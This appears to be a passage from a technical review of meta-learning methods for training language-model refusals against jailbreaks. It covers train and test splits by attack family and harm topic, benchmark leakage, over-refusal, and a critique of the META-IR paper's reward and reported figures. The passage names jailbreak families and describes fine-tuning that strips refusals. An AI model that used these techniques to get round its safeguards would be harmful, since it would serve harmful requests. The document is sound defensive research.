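An attack can also change the model's weights or activations. Qin and colleagues combined MLDG with a search for the small weight changes that raise the loss most, because plain MLDG does not control how sharply the loss rises around the weights before and after its inner step. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training against an attack on activations. The method finds the directions in activation space that a model currently relies on to refuse, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiments, disables all of them, and trains the model to refuse without them.

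A few methods are described as meta-learning even though their inner level changes neither the weights nor an attack. *META-IR* (Miraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats jailbreak families as tasks, but its inner loop is a tree search for a safer chain of reasoning about the prompt. The outer loop then updates the model to score well across families. Because the inner loop takes no gradient step on the weights, the factor $I - aH_S$ and the agreement term derived from it do not appear in the gradient.

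An inner step can also imitate tampering, in which someone fine-tunes a released model to remove its refusals. The inner step then lowers a harmful loss $L_H$, the loss on complying with harmful requests, and the outer loss measures whether refusals survive:

$$\min_w\; L_T\big(w - a\nabla L_H(w)\big) \;\approx\; \min_w\; L_T(w) - a\;g_H(w)\cdot g_T(w).$$

The formula has the same form as MLDG's outer term, but here the dot product of $g_H$ and $g_T$ normally starts negative instead of positive. Making compliance more likely makes refusal less likely, so the two gradients usually point in opposing directions and the inner step makes refusals worse. Outer training increases the dot product, moving the model towards weights at which learning to comply no longer undoes the refusals.

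Optimizing the weights after the inner step is right for tampering, because an attacker with a copy of the model will take that step. But Tamirisa and colleagues limit their threat model to attackers who fine-tune the model and exclude those who only write prompts, so a model can do well on their objective and still be vulnerable to a new jailbreak.

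## How training data is divided between the two levels

The kind of transfer that the two-level objective rewards depends on how the inner data $S$ differs from the outer data $T$. If both consist of role-play attacks, the outer loss measures how well refusals transfer from some role-play scripts to others, and a model can do well on it while still answering harmful requests in Base64. The split also determines which shortcuts remain available to the model, because relying on any cue that works in both datasets lowers both losses, even if the cue is unrelated to harm.

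### Five ways to split the prompts

A developer can split jailbreak prompts by disguise, by harmful request, by both or by neither. The developer can also ignore these labels and split the prompts by how far apart they are.

| Split | What the outer loss rewards | Shortcut that also lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Refusing new examples of known attacks on known topics | Spotting familiar wrappers or repeated requests |
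| By attack family | Refusing known topics in a new wrapper | Refusing anything that touches a dangerous topic |
| By harm topic | Refusing new topics in a known wrapper | Refusing the wrapper itself |
| By family and topic | Refusing new topics in a new wrapper | Relying on phrases that all the harmful data share |
| By distance | Refusing prompts that the model represents very differently | Depends on what the distance measures, which may be length or format |

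With a random split, $S$ and $T$ come from the same distribution, as they do in MAML. This split has some value because users write new role-play scripts all the time, but it doesn't train the model to generalize from one jailbreak technique to another.

A split by attack family does give that practice, but both sides usually cover the same topics. If $S$ has role-play requests about explosives and $T$ has Base64 requests about explosives, a model can lower the outer loss by refusing everything about explosives, including chemistry homework questions.

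*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for a related kind of attack, prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The experiment leaves each of four attack families out of training and validation in turn and uses it as the test set. The detector caught at least 99.90% of the attacks from every held-out family and raised no false alarms. Unlike jailbreaks, which have many goals, these attacks all have the same one, so a detector that recognizes that goal has a good chance of recognizing it in a new family.

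Refusals can transfer much less well than that. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that break off partway, which a model tends to continue even when the continuation is harmful. Safety tuning on three categories of these prompts left the model more vulnerable to most of the other categories. A developer might well have put all of these categories in one attack family, and a split by family can miss differences that affect transfer when its labels are that broad.

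Splitting by harm topic has the reverse problem, because both sets can contain the same style of attack. Suppose $S$ contains role-play requests about weapons and $T$ contains role-play requests about fraud. The phrase "stay in character" then predicts refusal in both sets, and a model that refuses all role-play gets a low loss on the harmful prompts. The obvious defense is to include harmless role-play prompts and penalize the model for refusing them.

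Splitting by family and topic together removes both of these shortcuts, but others remain. Harmful requests in public datasets tend to share wording, which a model can learn to recognize. *The Illusion of Intent* gives an example with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Probes for malicious intent often score almost perfectly on datasets other than the one they trained on, which looks like good generalization. The score is the probability that a probe rates a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. When the most telling words were removed, it fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, so the probes were ranking most pairs backwards. Refusals may be more robust than probes, but a model can transfer well between two datasets while relying on keywords.

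Splitting by distance needs no labels. The developer computes a vector for each prompt from the model's activations, groups nearby prompts together, and assigns groups that are far apart to different levels. This targets the distance term in the bound on test error given earlier.

*On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) measures how refusals of jailbreaks depend on that distance. Wang fine-tuned three open instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) with low-rank adapters on small subsets of WildJailbreak, a public collection of more than 80,000 examples. Wang extracted 47 prompts that have many close neighbours and chose 2,999 evaluation prompts at varied distances. The distances come from each model's own embeddings after dimensionality reduction, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model judged the answers.

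The shape of the resulting curve affects how to choose the split. If refusals fall off steeply with distance, training on $S$ already covers nearby prompts in $T$, so they add little and the outer data should come from far away. A flat curve could mean either that a few dozen examples teach something general or that the fine-tuned model refuses nearly everything. Testing the model on harmless prompts at the same distances would distinguish these explanations. Since every prompt comes from WildJailbreak, even the most distant ones may be closer to the training data than a new jailbreak technique would be.

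There is some independent evidence that distance in a model's representations matters. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that later fine-tuning makes a model easier to jailbreak when the new data resemble its safety training data, even if the new data are harmless. This finding is about how models lose refusals, and they may gain them differently. Training also moves the representations, so the two parts of a distance split may not stay far apart, and the developer would have to recompute the split from time to time.

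### A grid of five attack families and four topics

Suppose a developer has harmful requests on four topics and can wrap each request in any of five families of jailbreak attack, which gives 20 cells, one for each pair of topic and attack family. The developer wants to train on two levels, tune the settings on validation data, and then test on new attack families, new topics, and both at once. The following division works.

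| | Weapons | Hacking | Fraud | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role-play** | training | training | validation | test |
| **Encoding** | training | training | validation | test |
| **Optimized suffix** | training | training | validation | test |
| **Past tense** | validation | validation | validation | unused |
| **Persuasion** | test | test | unused | test |

Training, validation and test get six cells each. In the test cells, persuasion attacks about weapons and hacking measure transfer to a new attack family, the three trained families applied to drugs measure transfer to a new topic, and persuasion attacks about drugs measure transfer to both at once. The validation cells have the same structure, with past tense as the new family and fraud as the new topic.

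Two cells stay empty because their data can't be used for either validation or testing. Past-tense requests about drugs would expose the developer to the test topic if they were used for validation, and the developer has already tuned on the past tense, so they can't be used for testing. The same problem rules out persuasion attacks about fraud.

The six training cells supply both levels. An episode is one round of training with one assignment of those cells to $S$ and $T$. To split by family and topic at once, the developer picks one cell as the outer data and uses as inner data only the cells that differ from it in both respects. There are six ways to do this:

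| Episode | Inner data | Outer data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encoding and suffix attacks about weapons | Role-play about hacking |
| 2 | Encoding and suffix attacks about hacking | Role-play about weapons |
| 3 | Role-play and suffix attacks about weapons | Encoding about hacking |
| 4 | Role-play and suffix attacks about hacking | Encoding about weapons |
| 5 | Role-play and encoding attacks about weapons | Suffix attacks about hacking |
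| 6 | Role-play and encoding attacks about hacking | Suffix attacks about weapons |

Each round draws one episode at random and a fresh batch of prompts from its cells. Over a full cycle, every cell serves once as outer data and twice as inner data. When two cells differ in both family and topic, each serves as inner data for the other equally often. First-order MLDG needs this balance to keep about half of the gradient-agreement effect.

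With 100 requests per cell, the strict split trains the model on only 600 of the 2,000 prompts, and each episode uses half of those. A developer who cares only about new attack families could put all four topics into training, which doubles the training cells to 12 and leaves four each for validation and test. In both designs, the number of families is a tighter limit than the number of prompts, because three training families give the model only three pairs of wrappers to train on, however many prompts each family has.

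The outer step updates the lasting weights to refuse the outer prompts, so those prompts are not held out, even though the inner step doesn't use them. In the approximate form of the objective, the term $b\,L_T(w)$ is plain refusal training on $T$. After one cycle of the six episodes, the model has trained directly on refusing role-play, encoding and suffix attacks, so none of the three is unseen any more. A low outer loss shows that training is going well, but generalization can be measured only on the persuasion cells.

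Validation data affect the model less directly. The developer doesn't compute gradients on the past-tense cells, but uses them to choose the inner step size, the balance between harmful and harmless data, and when to stop training. Because the model is chosen partly for its results on these cells, those results will overstate its robustness. Suppose 20 trained models each have a true compliance rate of 30% on past-tense requests, and the developer tests each on 100 such requests. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will typically be around 21% by chance.

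### Attacks in one level or both: evidence from image classifiers

The grid puts attacks in both levels. Early work on image classifiers found that putting them only in the outer level usually worked at least as well, for reasons that apply only partly to language models.

The setting was few-shot image classification, the same problem that MAML addresses. An attacker adds a disturbance to an image, too small for a person to notice, that a program has computed to cause a mistake. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, introduced a method called adversarial querying. It fine-tunes on clean images in the inner step, attacks the outer images, and updates the starting weights so that the fine-tuned model still classifies them correctly:

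$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(w',\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big], \qquad w' = A(w,S).$$

Here $A$ is the fine-tuning procedure, $S$ is the clean inner data, and $x$ and $y$ are an outer image and its label. The disturbance $\delta$ may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, which was 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model classifies correctly.

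Without adversarial training, one few-shot method correctly classified 73.01% of clean images and 0% of attacked ones on MiniImageNet, a standard photo benchmark, with five examples per class. Adversarial querying raised robust accuracy to 31.52% but lowered clean accuracy to 57.87%. Ordinary adversarial training on all the training classes together, followed by fine-tuning, reached 25.33% robust accuracy and 39.13% clean accuracy. The ordinary version didn't include training on few-shot tasks, so its lower scores don't isolate the effect of which data is attacked.

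Goldblum and colleagues tested that separately, using MAML with attacks in either the outer data only or the data for both levels. They measured robust accuracy with projected gradient descent, an attack that adjusts the pixels over 20 steps to raise the loss. The last two columns give results when fine-tuning at test time also used attacked images.

| Task | Outer only | Both levels | Outer only, attacked fine-tuning | Both levels, attacked fine-tuning |
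|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 1 example per class | 88.72% | 82.23% | 89.01% | 88.97% |
| Omniglot, 5 examples | 95.85% | 77.73% | 96.14% | 95.65% |
| MiniImageNet, 1 example | 17.90% | 19.07% | 17.87% | 19.14% |
| MiniImageNet, 5 examples | 23.07% | 22.55% | 23.29% | 23.03% |

The large gaps are all on Omniglot, a fairly easy dataset of handwritten characters. On MiniImageNet, the two versions score within about a point of each other, and the version with attacks in both levels scores slightly higher with one example per class. That last comparison is weak evidence, though, because both models classified only 21% to 22% of clean images correctly, which is about chance for five classes.

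The last two columns explain the Omniglot result. A model that trains with attacks in both levels learns starting weights that suit fine-tuning on attacked images. At test time it is fine-tuned on clean images, so its inner step no longer matches the one used in training, and robustness drops. The gap nearly disappears when the test-time fine-tuning also uses attacked images. Leaving the inner data clean also halves the number of attacks to generate, and generating attacks takes more compute than any other part of this training.

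Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, got a similar result on MiniImageNet with one example per class. Attacks in the outer level alone gave nearly the same robust accuracy as attacks in both levels, across a range of attack strengths. Also using attacked images in test-time fine-tuning raised robust accuracy only from 22.9% to 23.5%.

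Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that the outer level should keep some clean data. Adversarial querying replaces the outer loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones. They instead kept the clean loss and added the attacked loss with a weight of 0.2. Adversarial querying was about 2 points more robust than their version but 11 points less accurate on clean images.

For refusal training, the equivalent of adversarial querying would put plain harmful requests in $S$ and jailbreaks in $T$. The argument for this split is weak for an ordinary chatbot, because the advantage on Omniglot came from matching the inner step to the fine-tuning done after release, and an ordinary chatbot isn't fine-tuned after release. The split would also remove jailbreaks from $L_S(w)$, the only term in MLDG that applies to the model people will use. The Omniglot result is more relevant when customers will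 fine-tune the model on ordinary data and the developer wants it to keep refusing harmful requests afterward.

These experiments also provide little evidence about unseen attacks. In terms of the grid, the image researchers held out topics but kept the attack family, since the test classes were new but the main test attack was the same kind of pixel disturbance used in training. When Goldblum and colleagues tried DeepFool, which can exceed the limit on pixel changes, the model that had scored 31.52% fell to 14.45%.

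### Where harmless data belongs

Harmless prompts play the part in refusal training that clean images play in image classification, and a shortage of them shows up as over-refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trace part of the problem to the gradients. Take a harmless prompt $x$ that looks dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. The model's preference for refusing it is

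$$m(w) = \log \pi_w(\text{refusal}\mid x) - \log \pi_w(\text{answer}\mid x).$$

Now take one training step of size $a$ on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and call their average gradient $g_{\text{harm}}$. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{answer}}$ be the gradients of the loss for refusing and for answering $x$. Since $m$ is the answering loss minus the refusing loss, its gradient is $g_{\text{answer}} - g_{\text{refuse}}$, and to first order the step changes it by

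$$m(w - a\,g_{\text{harm}}) - m(w) \;\approx\; a\,\big(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}}\big)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}.$$

The model becomes more inclined to refuse the harmless prompt whenever the harmful gradient lines up better with refusing it than with answering it, which is usually the case. Refusals of harmful requests are repetitive, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. Chen and colleagues found that ten directions held 82% to 89% of the squared length of the average harmful gradient in three models (Gemma-7B and two sizes of Llama 2). A positive contribution from those ten directions is enough to make the model more inclined to refuse if it is larger than the contribution from the remaining directions. This condition held for 70.3% to 83.7% of the harmless look-alikes they tested, depending on the model and the stage of training.

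The formula only roughly predicts how far each prompt moves, with a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.37 between predicted and actual changes. Chen and colleagues also caution that this effect may not be the only cause of over-refusal. Correct labels don't fully prevent over-refusal. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, compliance on a hard benchmark of look-alikes rose from 26.48% to 66.04%, leaving about a third unanswered. Their own method, which removes the ten refusal directions from the look-alikes' gradients and adds a loss that pushes the two kinds of prompt apart inside the model, reached 76.99%.

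This matters more in two-level training, because the inner step is a step of this kind and usually a large one. If $S$ contains only harmful prompts, the temporary model $w'$ refuses more harmless look-alikes than the released model does. The loss on harmless prompts in $T$ penalizes these refusals, and training can lower that loss in two ways. The developer wants it to reach weights at which learning to refuse role-play attacks no longer increases refusals of harmless Base64 prompts. But training can also make the released model too compliant, so that the inner step brings $w'$ back to the right level of refusal. Meanwhile, the term $L_S(w)$ contains no harmless data, so it pushes the released model towards refusing everything.

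Both levels need harmless data, because putting it only in $S$ fails for the reason given earlier. At each level, the harmless prompts should have the same wrappers as the harmful ones. Every cell in the grid would get a harmless counterpart, so role-play prompts about hacking would be matched with role-play prompts that ask how to secure a home network. The counterparts should follow the same split as the harmful prompts, including in the validation and test sets. A developer who validates only on harmful prompts will tend to pick the model that refuses most.

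Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, use ordinary single-level training to show how much the type of harmless data matters. They tried jailbreaks from WildJailbreak 64 times each on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept those that worked sometimes but not always. They then fine-tuned the model on the half of these that worked most often, paired with its own safe answers. Their harmless look-alikes are long role-play prompts.

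| Fine-tuning data | Attack success | Refusal of look-alikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and look-alikes, 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone taught the model to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Adding one harmless look-alike per jailbreak undid a little over half of the increase in look-alike refusals for the hardest jailbreaks and most of it for a random selection, but raised attack success by 3 to 5 points. Training on plain harmless prompts alone didn't reduce refusals of look-alikes at all. The problem was worse in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Its refusals of look-alikes rose from 14.3% to 90.0% after training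 on the hardest jailbreaks alone, and adding look-alikes brought them down only to 66.2%. A one-to-one ratio may be too low for the hardest prompts.

### Leakage between the parts

A careful split achieves little if the same request appears on both sides. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured how often requests repeat within AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests. They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request in the set exceeded a threshold. For comparison, they ran the same check on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

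| Similarity threshold | AdvBench duplicated | HarmBench duplicated | Mathematics problems duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 89% | 16% | about 6% (AdvBench size), 3.5% (HarmBench size) |
| 0.95 | over 45% | – | – |
| 0.99 | over 11% | – | – |

AdvBench has 520 requests, and at the loosest of these thresholds only about 11% of them are unique. If each request is assigned to $S$ or $T$ at random with equal probability, a group of $k$ near-copies ends up on both sides with probability $1 - 2^{1-k}$, which is 50% for a pair and 87.5% for a group of four. When a group is split this way, the outer loss on its requests measures memorization.

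Developers can avoid this by grouping the near-copies first and assigning each whole group to one side. Choosing the similarity threshold takes some judgement, because 0.99 leaves many paraphrases ungrouped and 0.85 merges so much of AdvBench that few independent requests remain. In the latter case, a developer would do better to collect new ones. Dividing the requests before wrapping them also helps. Otherwise, a split by attack family can put the same request about a stolen credit card in $S$ as role-play and in $T$ as Base64, which encourages the model to learn the topic shortcut.

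Duplicates also occur across datasets. Golchin and Wetter list JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench among the derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench, so training on AdvBench and testing on JailbreakBench is not a fully independent test. Chen and colleagues took some of their harmful training prompts from AdvBench and used JailbreakBench as one of their safety tests. Miraj and colleagues drew their training data from all of AdvBench and HarmBench plus 48,000 examples from WildJailbreak, and they also used WildJailbreak in their evaluation.

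Shared templates cause a similar problem in the attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors, notes that one public set of suffix attacks repeats the same request and varies mainly the suffix. To fix this, the researchers built 850 prompts, each with a different request, taking 520 from AdvBench and 330 from another public set. AdvBench is repetitive, so the number of truly different requests must be well below 850. All the prompts also follow one template, so they test new requests against a single attack.

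Family labels can mislead in the same way. The evaluation in *Beyond AUROC* covers twelve jailbreak families but only about eight techniques, because three families are persuasion attacks that differ in which model wrote them, two use an attacking model to refine the prompt, and two are suffix attacks. A developer who trains on two of the persuasion sets and tests on the third has not tested an unseen type of attack.

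The hardest data leak to rule out comes from the starting model's earlier training. Most experiments begin with an instruction-tuned model, and Gupta and colleagues point out that models such as Llama 3 have already had safety training. AdvBench has been public since 2023 and HarmBench since 2024, so the original developer may have trained on them, or on jailbreaks built from them, and outsiders usually can't check. If the model has already learned to refuse persuasion attacks, for example, holding them out of the grid doesn't make them unseen.

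Running every held-out attack on the starting model before two-level training is a partial check, because it shows which attacks the model already resists. When Gupta and colleagues sampled 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave no harmful answer to 2,607 of them in 64 attempts each, so refusing those after two-level training is not evidence that the training worked. Starting from a pretrained model without safety training avoids most of the problem, although its pretraining text may include published jailbreaks. Attacks that appeared only after the model's release are even safer as held-out tests.

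## Treating each type of jailbreak as a separate task

MLDG could train a language model's refusals with some attack families in the inner data and others in the outer data, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published an attempt. The closest work is META-IR, in which Miraj and colleagues treat each jailbreak family as a task and update the model across all of them. This reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.2% to 8.9%, but META-IR also adds reasoning, search and self-generated data, which may account for some of the drop. Its outer update averages over families, which single-level training can also do.

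### Reasoning traces and tree search

META-IR builds on *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to reason about a request before deciding whether to refuse it. A stronger model (GPT-4o in STAIR) writes training examples in a fixed format, with several titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer. For a role-play request about hacking, the stronger model might use the steps to point out the role-play, work out what the user wants the character to reveal, and conclude that the request should be refused. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the format to the model being trained.

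The next stage is Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. It builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The prompt is the root of the tree, and each reasoning step is a node. STAIR runs 200 rounds of search per prompt, and a typical round works like this:

1. Start at the prompt and move down the tree, choosing at each point the next step with the highest value of $v_i + c\sqrt{\ln N_i / n_i}$. Here $v_i$ is the step's estimated reward, $n_i$ is the number of earlier visits to it, $N_i$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $c = 1.5$. The square root favors steps that the search has rarely tried.
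2. At the end of the branch, sample four possible next steps from the model and pick one at random.
3. Let the model continue from there to a final answer.
4. Score the answer and use the score to update the estimated reward of every step on the path.

The model scores its own answers. After the search, STAIR pairs steps that follow the same partial reasoning but have clearly different estimated rewards, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-reward step in each pair. The updated model then searches again on new prompts, for three iterations in all. Each iteration uses about 10,000 prompts and takes around two million rounds of search.

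META-IR has the same stages and treats the search as its inner loop. At test time, it generates several answers and picks the one that a separate reward model scores highest. For difficult prompts, it uses beam search, which also scores partial answers and continues only the best ones.

### The reward

The search needs a reward that balances safety and helpfulness. Let $S$ be the safety score of an answer and $H$ its helpfulness score, both between $-1$ and $1$. STAIR uses

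$$R = SH + 2S.$$

The product $SH$ rewards helpfulness in a safe answer and penalizes it in a harmful one, because detailed instructions for a crime are worse than vague ones. The term $2S$ gives safety priority over helpfulness. STAIR's grader rates each answer as either safe ($S = 1$) or unsafe ($S = -1$), so a safe answer always scores at least 1 and an unsafe one at most $-1$.

META-IR adds a score $I$, also between $-1$ and $1$, for the quality of the reasoning:

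$$R = F(S)\,H + S + kI.$$

$F(S)$ controls how helpfulness counts at each level of safety, and $k$ is the weight on reasoning quality. Miraj and colleagues write that this reward keeps safety dominant, but whether it does depends on $F$ and $k$. The table shows three possible answers to a harmful request, with $F(S) = S$ as in STAIR and $k = 1$.

| Answer | $S$ | $H$ | $I$ | STAIR reward | META-IR reward |
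|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal after weak reasoning | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Detailed harmful answer after weak reasoning | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Vague harmful answer after good reasoning | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

With these settings, the vague harmful answer scores higher than the refusal because the reward uses $S$ in place of $2S$, which removes the guaranteed gap between safe and unsafe answers. STAIR's own reward with $kI$ added would still rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, as long as $k$ is below 1.

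### The outer update

After the search, META-IR scores the improved reasoning for each attack family $\tau$ and updates the weights to raise the average reward:

$$w \leftarrow w + c\,\nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R_\tau(w)\big],$$

where $c$ is now the outer learning rate and $R_\tau$ is the reward on family $\tau$. If $p_\tau$ is the probability of drawing family $\tau$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_w \sum_\tau p_\tau R_\tau(w) = \sum_\tau p_\tau \nabla_w R_\tau(w).$$

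This is the gradient of a single pooled objective in which family $\tau$ has weight $p_\tau$, so the family labels affect only these weights. Giving rare families more weight may well help, but a developer can do that in ordinary training by sampling them more often.

An MLDG version would take a temporary step that raises the reward on some jailbreak families, such as role-play attacks, then measure the reward on others, such as prompts that dictate how the reply begins. META-IR takes no such step, and it computes the outer reward on the same prompts it uses for the search.

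META-IR has two levels in a looser sense, because the outer update uses the results of an inner search. But this search looks for better answers to existing prompts, so the model gets no practice at extending refusals from one jailbreak family to another. Miraj and colleagues also allow step-level DPO in place of the reward update, which makes the training loop very close to STAIR's.

### Data and results

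Miraj and colleagues started from the same two models as STAIR, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. Their 50,000-example corpus contains about 2,000 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and 48,000 from WildJailbreak, including harmless look-alikes. They turned 10,000 safety prompts and 10,000 helpfulness prompts into reasoning examples. Each iteration used 5,000 examples of each kind, and the last two added 1,000 and 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. STAIR used the same amounts at each of these stages but from other datasets.

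The eight baselines are the unmodified model, chain-of-thought reasoning, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO, preference training with a safety constraint (SACPO), training on the model's own ratings, and STAIR-SFT. The table below shows results for four of them and for each stage of META-IR. The generalization score (higher is better) measures robustness to paraphrasing, role-play and other shifts in the prompts.

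| Method | Llama attack success | Llama generalization | Qwen attack success | Qwen generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.482 | 0.584 | 0.538 | 0.552 |
| DPO | 0.405 | 0.549 | 0.422 | 0.412 |
| SACPO | 0.345 | 0.497 | 0.360 | 0.541 |
| STAIR-SFT | 0.281 | 0.593 | 0.179 | 0.597 |
| META-IR, fine-tuning only | 0.254 | 0.528 | 0.298 | 0.649 |
| META-IR, iteration 1 | 0.196 | 0.571 | 0.237 | 0.558 |
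| META-IR, iteration 2 | 0.147 | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.481 |
| META-IR, iteration 3 | 0.089 | 0.667 | 0.092 | 0.512 |

Attack success falls at every stage on Llama, but on Qwen it jumps to 0.395 in the second iteration before dropping to 0.092. STAIR-SFT does better on Qwen than every version of META-IR except the last.

The generalization scores matter more for a method meant to handle new attacks. On Llama the score rises from 0.584 to 0.667, but on Qwen it peaks at 0.649 before the first iteration and ends at 0.512, below the unmodified model's score. Miraj and colleagues write that generalization improves consistently across the iterations, but that is not true on Qwen.

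Over-refusal doesn't seem to explain the lower attack success. The score for helpful answers to harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.872 to 0.879 on Llama and from 0.831 to 0.917 on Qwen.

The percentage improvements in the paper's text mostly disagree with its own table. These are the reductions from STAIR-SFT to the third iteration of META-IR:

| Measure | Llama, stated | Llama, recomputed | Qwen, stated | Qwen, recomputed |
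|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 64.1% | 68.3% | 63.7% | 48.6% |
| Overall harmfulness | 54.8% | 60.1% | 46.5% | 72.9% |
| Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | 47.9% | 66.2% | 38.9% | 51.8% |
| Safety violations | 52.9% | 71.1% | 49.0% | 70.5% |

Most of the stated figures are too low, so the errors don't look like an attempt to exaggerate. But the stated reduction in attack success on Qwen and the claimed 53.3% gain over DPO on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, are both too high. The MT-Bench scores are 6.9 and 9.1, a gain of 31.9%. The text and the table may come from different versions of the experiments, so it's hard to know how far to trust either.

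### What else could explain the improvement

Miraj and colleagues' most obvious omission is a comparison of META-IR with the full version of STAIR. STAIR-SFT is only STAIR's first stage, before any search or preference training. Zhang and colleagues tested the later stages on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, using persuasion and prompts that an attacking model refines over several attempts. Subtracting their safety scores from 1 gives Llama a harm score of 0.346 after the first stage and 0.120 after three iterations, a 65% reduction. META-IR's attack success rate is 68% lower than STAIR-SFT's. The two papers use different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but repeated search and retraining can evidently produce a drop of about this size without an outer loop over attack families.

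Repeating the search improves safety considerably. When Zhang and colleagues used all the prompts in one iteration, the Llama model's safety score was 0.734, compared with 0.880 when they spread the work over three. Selecting answers at test time with beam search raised the score to 0.939, which halved the remaining harm. META-IR includes both repeated search and answer selection, so comparing it with STAIR-SFT can't isolate the effect of the outer update.

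An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to show what each part contributes. Miraj and colleagues report that removing structured reasoning, meta-learning or self-generated data from META-IR makes the results worse. But their ablation table lists only the four stages of META-IR from the main results, with no row for a version with a part removed. In the text, they report that one score falls from 0.902 to 0.611 without structured reasoning, but 0.611 doesn't appear in the table. Some figures that appear in both tables also differ. For instance, Llama's safety-violation rate after fine-tuning is 0.193 in the main results and 0.133 in the ablation.

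The training data also weaken the claim that META-IR generalizes to unseen jailbreaks. Because the corpus includes all of AdvBench and HarmBench, tests built on either one use requests that were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed requests that overlapped with AdvBench and other evaluation sets from their jailbreak training data. META-IR's WildJailbreak tests have a similar weakness, because even new prompts from that collection may use techniques the model was trained on. The baselines were trained on the same corpus, so the overlap doesn't by itself favor META-IR over them. But the META-IR paper doesn't identify any attack family that was left out of training, so its results can't show transfer to an unseen attack.

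*AttentionSwitch* shows what such a test could look like. This defense learns which of a model's attention heads to adjust, and by how much. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) compares versions trained on different kinds of harmful prompt:

| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
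| Optimized suffixes only | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 10.08% |

The first version trained on no jailbreaks, yet it rejected almost as many attacks as the version trained on all three kinds of prompt. Neither version used a two-level objective. However, rejection rates were so high that the test could detect little benefit from adding jailbreak families, and the underlying model may have learned about some of the attacks in its original safety training.

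A direct test of META-IR would compare it with STAIR's three iterations, using the same corpus, reward and test-time selection for both methods and holding out several attack families from both. Adding the MLDG version of the objective as a third arm would show whether practicing transfer between families helps.

### Other uses of attack families

There is more work of this kind on images. *MetaAdvDet* (2019) trains on many small tasks to produce a detector of manipulated images that does better than earlier methods on new attacks. *MAD Meta Adversarial Defense Benchmark* (2026) also covers unknown attacks and learning from a few examples of them. Both follow the few-shot pattern of MAML, with inner and outer data from the same task, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that has to refuse the first example it sees.

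A separate safety filter suits the few-shot setting better, because developers can update it whenever they find a new attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tests such a filter on successive waves of unfamiliar jailbreaks and updates it with low-rank adapters after each wave. The filter took 2 to 38 update steps to reach its best performance, with a median of 2. It did this with ordinary continual training, so a MAML-style filter would have little room to adapt faster on most waves.

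Two other methods for language models divide attacks into groups but train on the groups in sequence:

- *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) puts safety training into low-rank adapters. It divides 15 jailbreak methods into three groups and introduces a new group in each training round.
- *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) uses some attack methods for supervised fine-tuning and saves four more complex ones for reinforcement learning. The "meta-operations" in its full title are basic tricks that jailbreaks use, such as hiding a request inside a decryption task.

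In both methods, the later attacks are new to the model when a stage begins, but the model then trains on them. Neither method has an inner step, so both are single-level training with a planned order of data, although the second method's two stages look a bit like inner and outer data.

The word "meta" causes some confusion in this area. For example, the Meta-Attacker in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) is a model that produces new jailbreaks.

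### MetaDefense

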